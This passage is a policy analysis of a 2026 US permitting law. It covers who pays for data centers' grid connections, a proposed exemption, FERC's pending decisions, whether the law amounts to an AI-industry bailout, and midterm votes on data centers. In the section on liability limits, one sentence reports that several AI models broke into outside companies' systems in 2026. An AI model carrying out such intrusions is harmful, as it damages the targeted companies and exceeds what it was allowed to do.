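The AI Now Institute's case is weaker as a prediction about the Act's total effect. The Act makes gas pipelines easier to build, which should hold gas prices down in some places, even if exports and data centers use part of the new supply. It should also bring more power plants onto the grid. The drop in operating costs that Resources for the Future projects would probably be worth more to customers than the data center charge, although if the Act leads to many more data centers, they will get some of the benefit.

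Kircher and Cha also write that the Act would reduce the cost of connecting data centers to the electricity grid. This is doubtful, since section 2107 raises the price of transmission for those customers. Their claims about delays and on-site gas plants are better supported. For on-site plants, the Act makes pipelines easier to build and adds no charge. This difference gives developers a small extra reason to choose gas, which works against Evergreen Action's hope that the Act will bring them back to the grid.

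### The House's Ratepayer Protection Act

The House had already passed its own bill on data center costs, the *Ratepayer Protection Act*, by 417 votes to 3. An early text of the bill sets a standard that the rates a utility charges a large customer should recover the "full, incremental cost" of any upgrade to power plants, transmission lines or local distribution lines that the utility needs to serve that customer.

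This is broader than section 2107 because it includes power plants and local lines, but it is also much weaker. The bill requires state regulators only to *consider* adopting the standard, for customers with demand of 100 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. It amends a 1978 law under which Congress has often asked states to consider policies on electricity. A state has to study the proposal and reach a decision, but it can reject the standard.

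For transmission, the House standard matches the middle row of the table above. In a state that adopted it, the data center would pay $72 million and everyone else would pay the same as before. The Act would have the data center pay $120 million, which would lower what other customers pay.

A supporter of the House bill said in committee that it would turn President Trump's "ratepayer protection pledge" into law. According to Grid Strategies' *Federal Transmission Pricing Vol. 1* (2026), the president, governors and the largest technology companies signed the pledge. It commits new large customers to pay for all the electricity and infrastructure they need. If the companies keep that promise, part of the Act's extra $35 billion is money they had already agreed to pay. The rest is the charge for the old grid, which is $48 million a year in the example. A law is still worth more than a pledge,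 because a company can abandon a pledge when it is short of money.

Heinrich blocked the House bill in the Senate. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports that he thought it didn't go far enough and proposed an alternative. The Act does go further on transmission, because it uses a federal rule instead of a standard that states may reject. But power plants account for a growing share of the cost to other customers, and the House bill at least mentioned that problem explicitly.

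It is also hard to give the Act's sponsors much credit for courage on this point, because the vote was nearly unanimous and almost everyone in Congress wanted to be seen making data centers pay. Keeping the rule once companies asked for exceptions was a harder test.

### The exemption in S. 5854

On 3 December, the day Trump signed the Act, the Senate passed a bill to change it. *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), a draft letter to House leaders, identifies the bill as S. 5854 and complains that it passed "with no debate and no vote". The complaint is accurate, because Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill immediately if no senator objects. Any of the Act's Senate sponsors could therefore have stopped the bill by objecting.

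*Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) gives the bill number as S. 5848 and describes the same exemption, which would free data centers from paying for grid upgrades if they mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or "other communications-related services". The provision first appeared in November, in a package of supposedly technical changes to the Act.

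An innocent reason for such an exemption is that Congress may not have meant to charge phone and cable companies for the buildings where they route calls and internet traffic, which have little in common with AI data centers. But few of these buildings use close to 100 megawatts, so a size threshold would leave most of them out without a special exemption.

The wording might be read too broadly. The November version excluded facilities used primarily for internet access and "information services". In an analysis Johnson quotes, Earthjustice said this might cover all cloud services, such as Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, as well as the data centers that answer questions for ChatGPT and Claude, though the effect was uncertain.

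Earthjustice's reading is plausible. Federal communications law defines an information service as a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information" over telecommunications. Congress wrote that definition in 1996, but it describes a chatbot like ChatGPT well. A data center that only trains new models might still have to pay, because it isn't offering a service to the public. Many data centers both train models and run them for the public, and their owners would have a strong reason to classify them as communications facilities.

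If regulators accepted that reading, the largest companies could avoid section 2107 for much of their business, and it would be fair to call the section "token." A narrow reading, limited to phone and internet providers, would make little difference to the $55 billion.

As of 4 December, House leaders planned to bring up the bill, probably on 8 December, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch was campaigning against it. The bill also includes useful protections for landowners, such as letting FERC make a transmission developer restore damaged land, so members who dislike the exemption have a reason to vote for the bill anyway.

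### What FERC still has to decide

FERC was working on data centers before the Act passed. In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked it to take charge of connecting customers above 20 megawatts to the transmission system, a job mainly left to utilities and states until then. In June 2026, FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or fix them. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that this fell short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

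FERC's public guide, *Cost Transparency and Customer Protection Initiatives*, presents the orders as partly a way to protect other customers. But consumer advocates from five states in PJM's region said the order to PJM failed to address who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Section 2107 requires FERC to answer that question.

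FERC's caution about state powers may affect its answer. In October it rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads, which would have cut power to data centers that hadn't brought enough new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. The Act should make the discrimination objection easier to overcome for transmission charges, because Congress has now told FERC to treat data centers differently. The jurisdiction objection remains, since states still control retail rates.

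FERC's most important decision will be which upgrades count as a data center's own. A substation at the data center's gate is easy to assign, but a new line that serves three data centers, a growing suburb and a factory is harder. If FERC counts only the lines that nobody else would ever use, data centers will pay for little beyond their share of the existing grid. If it counts every upgrade that is needed a few years sooner because of a data center, they could pay for lines that the region would have needed anyway.

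FERC also has to decide how to treat data centers that already have a connection or a signed contract. Charging them would raise more money, but the companies would argue that they had invested under the old rules. Someone will probably sue whatever FERC decides, and Congress left little guidance on such disputes. Earthjustice noted in November that the bill had no committee reports or other legislative history to clarify its "very substantial ambiguities".

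FERC took just over a year to turn its 2022 proposal on interconnection queues into a final rule, and about two years for its rule on regional transmission planning. Grid operators then had to file their own versions for approval. At that pace, most data centers would not pay the new charges before 2028, and FERC's other new tasks under the Act could delay them further. Until the charges begin, new data centers will keep connecting under the old rules. Each year that costs are pooled, the customers in the example would pay $21 million more than before the data center arrived, whereas the Act's rule would have saved them $48 million.

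## Is the Act a bailout of the AI industry?

The Act is probably not a bailout in the usual sense of a measure meant to save a business from failing. There is little sign that Congress wrote it for that purpose, and most of its help would come too late for a company that runs out of money in the next few years. The Act should still help AI companies, and the help may be worth much more to them than the new charges cost. The word "bailout" better describes some of the government's other favors to the industry.

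### What AI Now meant by a bailout

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, meaning the government would cover some of the losses if the investment went badly. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* recounts that she retracted the remark after a public outcry. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that officials said the idea was not under consideration.

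The AI Now Institute argued in an op-ed that month that a bailout had already begun, partly through changes in regulation. On this view, a bailout can happen before anyone has gone broke. Amba Kak was a little more cautious, and the AI Now Institute's *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here* quotes her as saying that the government was "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what", meaning to take on its risk of loss.

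The word "backdoor" came from a different argument. In slides for an April 2026 webinar, the AI Now Institute (2026) listed "backdoor deals" on subsidies and energy rates among the ways big technology companies had rigged the AI market. In later slides, it called the market "precarious" and the government bailout "already underway". The Institute seems to have joined the two ideas in its statement on the Act, but the announcement doesn't define the combined phrase.

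The AI Now Institute gave its fullest list of examples of a bailout in its recommendations to federal policymakers. The list included direct federal investment in AI companies, tax breaks for data centers, faster adoption of AI by government agencies, help with foreign sales, and the loan to restart Three Mile Island. It also included the financial support proposed in President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits, but not faster permits. Under AI Now's definition, the support must also be meant to prevent a collapse.

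### Overt and covert bailouts

Several critics of the Act rely on a framework from law professor Cheryl Block's *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (1992). Block wrote the article after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, in which hundreds of American savings banks failed. She defines a bailout as government help "specifically designed or intended to assist enterprises facing financial distress" and to keep them from failing.

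An overt bailout is easy to recognize, because the government gives a troubled company money, a loan or a loan guarantee. Congress did this for the carmaker Chrysler in 1980. A covert bailout helps such a company through a special tax break, relief from a regulation or protection from foreign competition. In 1981, for example, Congress gave steel companies extra time to meet air pollution standards because the industry was struggling. Two years later, the Reagan administration raised tariffs on imported motorcycles with large engines. The tariff order didn't mention Harley-Davidson, but no other American company made motorcycles with engines of that size.

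For help to count as a covert bailout under Block's definition, it has to meet these conditions:

- The companies are in financial distress, which Block takes to mean that they are unlikely to meet their financial obligations in the near future.
- The government intends to keep them from failing. A benefit that is only a by-product of some other policy doesn't count.
- The help comes through taxes, regulation or trade protection instead of payments, loans or guarantees.

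Block distinguishes bailouts from incentive subsidies, which encourage an activity the government favors and are often open to healthy companies too. A tax credit for research is an incentive, even if a struggling company claims it. The two can overlap, because Congress can want to rescue a company and encourage an activity at the same time. Block calls such cases mixed-motive bailouts and warns that the other goals can obscure the rescue.

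Block also counts some help given before a crisis as a bailout. In 1957, private insurers would cover nuclear plants for no more than $60 million per accident, and power companies told Congress that they would not build reactors without protection from larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act capped the industry's liability at $560 million and committed the government to pay up to $500 million of that. Although no nuclear company was failing at the time, Block calls the law a prospective bailout because its main purpose was to protect the industry from claims that could have bankrupted it. Price-Anderson is the best precedent for AI Now's view that a rescue can begin before a crash.

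### The case for calling the Act a bailout

In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) apply Block's framework to the Act. They concede that there is no explicit provision in the text charging taxpayers for a rescue, but argue that "there doesn't really need to be". In their view, the Act would write the AI industry's energy policies into law, help it build data centers, and shield it from the market discipline that companies normally face for overspending.

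Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's evidence that the Act is a rescue is mainly the government's other actions at the time. Federal agencies were giving AI companies contracts and loosening the rules on the companies' debt. In November, as investors began to sell AI stocks, the White House also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see the Act as the industry's attempt to secure longer-lasting protection before Democrats took control of Congress in January.

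In *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (2026), Sarah Bloom Raskin and Kristina Karlsson predict a bailout in two phases. They call the Act the first phase, a "regulatory AI bailout", and expect a financial bailout at taxpayers' expense to follow. Raskin is a former governor of the Federal Reserve and a former deputy Treasury secretary. She and Karlsson compare the Act to two laws from 1980 and 1982 that freed thrifts from restrictions in the hope that they would recover. The thrifts took bigger risks, and the eventual rescue cost taxpayers more than $120 billion.

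Block's history supports part of this comparison, because it shows that less visible early aid can fail and lead to an expensive rescue. Congress gave failing thrifts special tax treatment in 1981, years before it paid for the large rescue.

But deregulating the thrifts was dangerous because the government insured their deposits. Depositors had no reason to withdraw their money from a reckless thrift, so its managers could gamble with funds that the government would have to replace. The Act doesn't insure AI companies' lenders. It changes the rules for building pipelines and power lines, while the laws of the 1980s changed what a financial institution could do with other people's money. Congress also deregulated airlines and trucking at about that time, and it didn't have to pay for a rescue as large as that of the thrifts.

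Raskin's second phase doesn't depend on the Act either. In an October *Atlantic* article that she reprints with the piece, she warns that the Federal Reserve can lend to companies in "unusual and exigent circumstances" and that Trump could use this power to rescue his allies. The Federal Reserve had that power before the Act and would have kept it if the Act had failed. After 2008, Congress limited such loans to broad programs to stop the Federal Reserve from rescuing individual companies. Raskin fears that such limits would not hold under Trump, which is a good reason to strengthen them but little reason to vote against a permitting bill.

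The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power, makes the most detailed case that the industry may need rescuing. Matthew Scherer wrote its report and co-wrote the article in *The Nation*, so the two are best treated as one argument. Scherer writes that companies asking for a bailout usually claim to be too important to fail, or to be innocent victims of events. He cites a late 2025 post by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, which said that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". Scherer reads this as groundwork for a later bailout request, and argues that Congress should refuse it.

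Other groups had counted faster permitting as help for the industry before the Act was introduced. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First*, published in June 2026, listed it among the ways the federal government favored AI, along with military and surveillance contracts and weak antitrust enforcement. It argued that these policies had made AI seem "too strategic to fail". This is a reasonable account of favoritism, but favoritism is not necessarily a bailout, because a government can also favor an industry that is doing well.

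### Is the AI industry in distress?

Some AI companies may be in financial trouble, but the industry as a whole probably isn't. Raskin's *Atlantic* article gives the most specific evidence of trouble. In September, Oracle invoked "force majeure", a contract term for events beyond a company's control, to delay paying debt on a data center. In October, OpenAI cut its revenue projections significantly, and the share price of CoreWeave, a data center company with heavy debts, plunged. Investors also rushed to buy credit-default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults.

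On 20 November, the Revolving Door Project said in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) that financial markets looked to be "buckling" under the AI industry's contradictions.

Oracle's delay is the closest of these to Block's idea of distress because it involves a debt that was due, but a dispute over one data center doesn't show that Oracle can't pay its bills. A lower share price or revenue forecast is bad news for investors, but many companies survive both.

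Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the most on data centers and are among the richest companies in the world. They could lose a great deal of money on AI and still make large profits from advertising, software, shopping and older cloud services. OpenAI and CoreWeave don't have an older business of that size to cover such losses.

Open Markets reports that eight American technology companies were worth $22 trillion in March 2026. They made up 36 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with 15 percent for the top eight at the peak of the dot-com boom. Open Markets valued OpenAI at $840 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion. These figures show how much investors could lose, and many households would share the loss because roughly 60 percent of Americans own stock. But the figures don't show that the companies were failing, since a company valued at $840 billion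 can usually raise more money by selling shares as long as investors remain confident in it.

Open Markets says that AI revenues would have to grow by orders of magnitude within a few years to repay the industry's debts. It also treats much of what the industry says about the technology as hype, citing the March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months. This part of the report looks much weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The warning about debt could still be right, because competition can keep the price of even an extremely useful technology too low to repay the people who financed it.

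If some of the companies failed, their data centers would still exist. A bankruptcy court could sell the buildings and chips to new owners at a lower price, and customers might hardly notice. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argues that technology companies fail all the time and that none is "too big to fail" the way a bank can be.

The lenders are a better reason to worry about a bailout. In *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, Dayen (2026) reports that private credit companies, which make loans outside the banking system, own many AI-related assets. Their parent companies often own life insurers, which hold some of the riskier loans. If an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders. Other insurers finance these funds, and many states let them take some of the cost off their taxes. The public could therefore end up paying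 for bad data center loans without a vote in Congress.

The government has also protected the technology industry's money before. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, federal regulators protected all its depositors, including many technology companies whose deposits far exceeded the insurance limit. The Revolving Door Project says that investors, including Sacks, had lobbied for the rescue, and calls it almost certainly the fastest major federal bailout in history. Readers can reasonably expect the industry to ask for help again, and can reasonably doubt last year's assurances that the government would refuse.

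### Is the help aimed at AI companies?

Supporters of the Act can answer that its main rules apply to almost any large project that needs federal approval. In *The Left is Misrepresenting the Permitting Reform Bill*, Lowman (2026) calls the left's attacks "misguided" and the Act "a monumental affordability and climate bill".

A law's general wording doesn't prove much by itself about whether it is a bailout. In 1971, Congress passed a law offering loan guarantees to any major business that met certain conditions. But the law allowed only $250 million of guarantees at a time, exactly the amount the aircraft maker Lockheed wanted, and no new commitments after two years. No other company ever received a guarantee. Block rightly treats this as a bailout of Lockheed.

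The Act differs from a bailout of the AI industry because many others can use it. Its limits on lawsuits also benefit wind farms, highways, mines and gas export terminals, and faster grid connections mostly help renewable energy and storage. The Act's critics also name beneficiaries outside AI. Raskin and Karlsson mention renewable energy projects and Trump's golf course in a Washington park. Johnson adds Elon Musk's spaceports and notes that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, supports the Act.

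Another bill in Congress, the Protect American AI Act, was aimed specifically at data centers. It would have limited lawsuits over the environmental reviews behind AI data centers' permits. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026) reports that a House committee put off its vote on the bill in March. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes how opponents fought the bill and says it would have exempted data centers from key environmental laws. BAAJA gives data centers some of the same protection from lawsuits, but only as part of protection it gives everyone.

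BAAJA's provisions specifically for data centers mostly work against a bailout. They charge data centers more for transmission, require utilities to report their sales to data centers, and help local governments negotiate with data centers.

The Act could still be a mixed-motive bailout, with help for AI companies as one purpose among several. The timing gives this some support, because the votes came while investors were worried about AI debt. But the text is older than most of those worries. Capito introduced the Act before OpenAI's revenue cut and CoreWeave's plunge, and its 150-day limit on lawsuits had already appeared in the permitting bill that failed in 2024. AI companies may well have wanted the Act to pass because they were nervous, but Block's test depends on the government's motives.

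### Who bears the cost, and do AI companies come out ahead?

The Act pays AI companies nothing, which is the simplest reply to AI Now. But a bailout doesn't have to cost the government anything. Chrysler repaid its guaranteed loans about seven years early, and the government, which had taken the right to buy Chrysler stock as security, sold that right for $311 million. Block still calls the deal a bailout because taxpayers carried a risk that private lenders had refused.

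The harm from the Act's looser rules falls mostly on people who live near new pipelines and power lines, and on customers whose energy prices rise if data centers use the new supply. This harm doesn't appear in the federal budget and is harder to measure than a loan, and the people affected are less likely to be compensated than a lender is to be repaid. AI Now is right to count it, but the same people would bear much of it if the pipeline supplied a steel mill instead of a data center.

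The new charges are too small to rule out a large net benefit to the industry. Grid Strategies estimates them at about $3.5 billion a year, which is 0.5% of the $700 billion that Myers West says the four biggest spenders planned for 2026. Raskin and Karlsson also expect some companies to avoid the charges by building their own gas plants.

Waiting for power can cost a company far more than the Act's extra charge. Suppose a company has spent $5 billion on the buildings for a 500-megawatt data center and pays 8 percent interest. Each year of waiting costs it $400 million, while the Act's pricing rule could add about $69 million a year compared with sharing all the costs. If the Act got the data center connected about two months sooner, the interest saved would cover a year of the extra charge, and connecting it a full year sooner would save enough to cover nearly six years.

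That saving depends on the Act bringing the connection forward. A transmission line that opens in 2032 does little for a company that can't pay its debts in 2027, though the prospect of it might make borrowing easier in the meantime. If Congress had wanted to save AI companies from a crash, it could have chosen a much faster measure.

More power could even hurt some of the weaker companies. The power shortage limits how many data centers can open, which lets existing ones charge higher rents and computing prices. If the Act ends the shortage, a company like CoreWeave would face more competition while still paying off expensive equipment. More power helps a company whose finished buildings are waiting for electricity, but not one whose customers pay too little to cover its debts.

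The follow-up bill to exempt some data centers from the new charges comes much closer to Block's description, because it removes a cost from particular companies. If regulators read the exemption broadly, it would be a special favor to the AI industry. Even then, a profitable company that escapes a modest charge has received a subsidy, which would be a bailout only if the charge had threatened to bankrupt the company.

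### Other federal help for the industry

Some of the other measures that AI Now and the authors in *The Nation* cite look more like bailouts than the Act does.

| Measure | Is it aimed at AI companies? | Who bears the cost or risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The Act | No, it covers most kinds of infrastructure | People near the projects and energy customers |
| Relief from some rules for data center bonds | Yes | Investors who buy the bonds |
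| Limits on liability for cybersecurity incidents | Partly, since other companies could also benefit | Victims of the incidents |
| Federal backing for the $1 billion Three Mile Island loan | Partly, since the plant is to power Microsoft's data centers | Taxpayers, if the borrower can't repay |
| Immediate tax deduction for the full cost of equipment | No, it covers most business equipment | Taxpayers |

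The relief for data center bonds is the most worrying. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, signaled in the summer of 2026 that it would exempt certain data center debt from important requirements. They argue that the exemption makes it easier to package risky AI loans and sell them throughout the financial system. This resembles the savings-and-loan crisis much more than a permitting law does, because it spreads the losses to people who had no part in the original loans. If enough pension funds and insurers bought the bonds, the pressure for a public rescue would grow.

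The liability proposal resembles the Price-Anderson Act. Several AI models broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, and their developers could face large claims. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say the White House presented its proposal as an update of "aging" rules, but that it protects AI developers from paying for such hacks. If the claims could bankrupt a developer and the government limited them for that reason, the proposal would be a prospective bailout under Block's precedent, but if the claims were small compared with the companies' wealth, it would be ordinary favoritism.

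These measures make it more plausible that the Trump administration wants to protect the industry from its losses. They are weaker evidence of why Congress passed the Act, since two of its four Senate sponsors are Democrats with no part in the administration's decisions. Washington University in St. Louis' *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts* describes later research in which Block found hidden help after the 2008 crisis in tax credits and generous readings of the tax rules. Block looked at each measure separately, and several suspicious measures don't make every law passed in the same year a bailout.

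### A dispute about facts or about a word?

The disagreement is partly factual. People disagree about how close AI companies are to failing, whether Congress meant to save them, and how much sooner the Act will get them electricity. Companies' accounts and FERC's decisions should settle much of the first and third questions over the next few years. Intent is harder to prove, but lobbying records and the sponsors' correspondence could change the answer.

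Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, including that the Act brings data centers more power, that the companies gain more than they pay, and that they would have survived without it. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer could still object that the government had helped an overextended industry avoid the consequences of its spending, while most supporters could accept the same facts and call the Act infrastructure policy.

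The choice of word matters because "bailout" has been "a term of abuse" since the 2008 financial crisis, as *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (Casey and Posner, 2016) observes. It suggests that the companies have already failed and that the public is paying for their mistakes. AI Now hasn't established that either is true of the Act. "Subsidy" is less dramatic but more accurate, because a subsidy can go to a healthy company and take the form of looser rules. AI Now could have said that Congress was making it easier for a speculative industry to expand while other people carried part of the cost. That is a serious charge, and most of the evidence for it would hold even if no AI company ever needed rescuing.

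## What did voters say about data centers, and why did Congress pass the Act?

Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them directly, as AI Now said. They also elected some supporters of moratoria, but only about one in six winning congressional candidates had backed a moratorium. Congress passed the Act within a month of the election, before the winners took office. The outgoing Republican majority wanted to finish it, and enough Democrats preferred that deal to the chance of a better one in 2027.

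### The local ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, communities in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won all but one. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) connects the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

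Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that more than half of the measures were in Ohio. The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which is far less than a large AI data center needs. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright. Illinois had seven measures, some of them nonbinding advisory questions. A Wisconsin community will now require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

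The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. Harwood already had a multibillion-dollar data center on the way, which the measure would not have affected. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor, who opposed the measure, warned against treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers. That warning is fair, and it also applies to some of the votes on the other side, such as the one in Wisconsin.

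Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, give a higher count of 47 measures. They write for More Perfect Union, the media organization that held the People's AI Assembly with AI Now. They call all 47 measures moratoria, though some were permanent bans and others were advisory. By their count, 77 percent of the 265,967 people who voted on the measures favored some restriction.

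That is a landslide, but among a very small group: more than 100 million Americans vote in a typical midterm, so fewer than three in a thousand had a data center measure on their ballot. Those who did lived in places where somebody had cared enough to put the question to a vote, often because a developer was interested in the area.

Polls are better evidence of what everyone else thinks. In a Gallup survey from the spring, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). People often oppose things near their homes that they would accept elsewhere, so this doesn't show that seven in ten want to stop construction nationally. Trapnell reports a result closer to AI Now's claim, an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban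 on new data center construction. But Ohioans may not be typical of the country, because their state has more than 200 data centers and they had just been through a Senate campaign about them.

None of these local results conflicts with the Act, which leaves zoning to local governments.

### Did data centers decide the election?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centers. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that data centers featured in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television ads. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Republican Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers". Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina after running ads against "Data Center Darline", an incumbent who had received $4.5 million from the AI industry.

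Newsweek tried to measure the effect by scoring every member of Congress on AI policy. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it published the results, 13 were "AI boosters". That count alone doesn't show that supporting AI cost them their seats, because Republicans in Congress mostly support data centers. A bad election for Republicans would defeat many boosters even if no voter had thought about AI. To find an effect, we would need to know whether boosters lost more often than other Republicans in similar districts.

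Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). It concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups that favor AI safety had done well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

Both accounts can be partly right. A candidate who attacks data centers may be attacking high electricity bills in a way that voters remember, and it's hard to separate the two issues. The ballot measures are stronger evidence than the congressional races because each covered one subject.

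### What the winners had promised

AI Now said voters had elected representatives "who are championing data center moratoria". Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, checked the public positions of 393 winning congressional candidates and 34 winning governors for *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). The results were preliminary, with several races undecided.

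Among the winning candidates for Congress, 16 percent, or roughly 63 members, supported a ban or moratorium, and another 62 percent supported regulation or building under certain conditions. Data Center Watch counted support for federal, state or local moratoria, so the number who want a national one must be smaller. Among the winners, 23 percent of Democrats and 3 percent of Republicans supported a ban or moratorium.

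AI Now's description fits governors better. About 35 percent of the winning candidates for governor supported a ban or moratorium, including half of the Democrats. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won the Texas Senate race, proposed a milder measure, ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which may cost Texas as much as $3.3 billion.

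Candidates who supported data center moratoria had also won in Michigan's August primaries. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, who supported state and local moratoria, won the Democratic Senate nomination over a candidate backed by technology companies and utilities. Donavan McKinney, who wanted a federal moratorium, won a House primary.

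AI Now was right that voters had elected champions of moratoria, but a reader of its statement could easily assume that these champions were typical of the new Congress. The most common position was regulation, and the Act's sponsors could argue that they were offering some, since the Act makes large data centers pay more for the grid.

### The moratorium bill

Congress already had a bill that would do what AI Now wanted, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced it on 25 March 2026. It would stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide "until strong national safeguards are in place" for workers, consumers, communities, civil rights and the environment, according to Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide* (2026). The moratorium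 has no end date, so it could last for years if Congress couldn't agree on the safeguards.

Food & Water Watch had called for a national moratorium the year before, and hundreds of other groups followed. Local governments had moved faster, and by March they had introduced, considered or adopted at least 63 moratoria, about 54 of which had passed.

Congress has not passed the Sanders bill, which will expire with this Congress in January. Its supporters can introduce it again, but a national moratorium is still unlikely with the new members. Even if all of the roughly 63 winners in the Data Center Watch count supported one, they would be far short of a majority, and Trump could veto it. The election gave moratoriums much better prospects in the states than in Washington.

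### The Senate votes

The sponsors introduced the Act five weeks before the election. The Senate took it up six days after the election, in a lame-duck session, when the outgoing Congress meets before the next one begins. Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026) and Johansson give the main Senate votes.

| Date | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Senate: limit debate and move forward | 73 | 25 |
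| 16 November | Senate: limit debate on the substitute text | 70 | 27 |
| 18 November | Senate: adopt the substitute | 69 | 27 |
| 18 November | Senate: limit debate on the whole bill | 65 | 31 |
| 19 November | Senate: pass the bill | 62 | 33 |
| 1 December | House: accept the Senate's text | 249 | 176 |

Limiting debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, while passing a bill takes only a simple majority. The 65 to 31 vote to limit debate was therefore opponents' last real chance to stop the Act in the Senate, and they fell six votes short.

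Republicans had 53 seats and could not reach 60 votes alone. Forty-seven Republicans voted for the final bill, along with 14 Democrats and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Most news reports count King as a Democrat and report 15 Democratic votes for the bill. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, voted yes. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, voted no, along with 30 Democrats and Sanders. Five senators didn't vote.

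Support for the bill shrank as the votes went on. Six Democrats who voted on 16 November to limit debate voted against passage three days later: Richard Blumenthal, Kirsten Gillibrand, Andy Kim, Jon Ossoff, Jeanne Shaheen and Raphael Warnock. Johansson warns against counting the early votes as endorsements. A senator may let a bill go forward in the hope of improving it.

Warnock said afterward that he supported permitting reform but had expected an amendment process, which the Senate never held. He wanted stronger safeguards for air and water and more local input on data centers.

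The main amendment senators accepted was the sponsors' own substitute. On 19 November, objections on the Senate floor blocked a proposed agreement to vote on other amendments, as well as a late package of changes from the bill's managers. Such agreements usually need every senator's consent, so one opponent can block them. Attempts to meet the Tribal objections failed during the same negotiations.

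Hawley's four amendments to protect landowners also got no vote. He had announced them because the Act makes it easier to run transmission lines across farms, and he said the Act favored data centers and industry at farmers' expense. Some protections for landowners later appeared in S. 5854, the follow-up bill that the Senate passed on the day the Act was signed.

### The House vote and the signing

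The House had passed a narrower permitting bill in 2025. According to Joule Post's *Senate Passes BAAJA Permitting Bill 62-33 and Sends It to the House* (2026), the House could accept the Senate's text, return to its own, or let the session end without passing either. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate, where it had just lost 11 votes in ten days. Henderson's *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to finish after Thanksgiving, before Democrats took control.

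On the other side, Gumm describes a letter in which more than 120 legal scholars urged the House to change the bill significantly or vote it down. *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats* (Williams, 2026) reports that House Democratic leaders and the NAACP, the civil rights organization, also opposed it.

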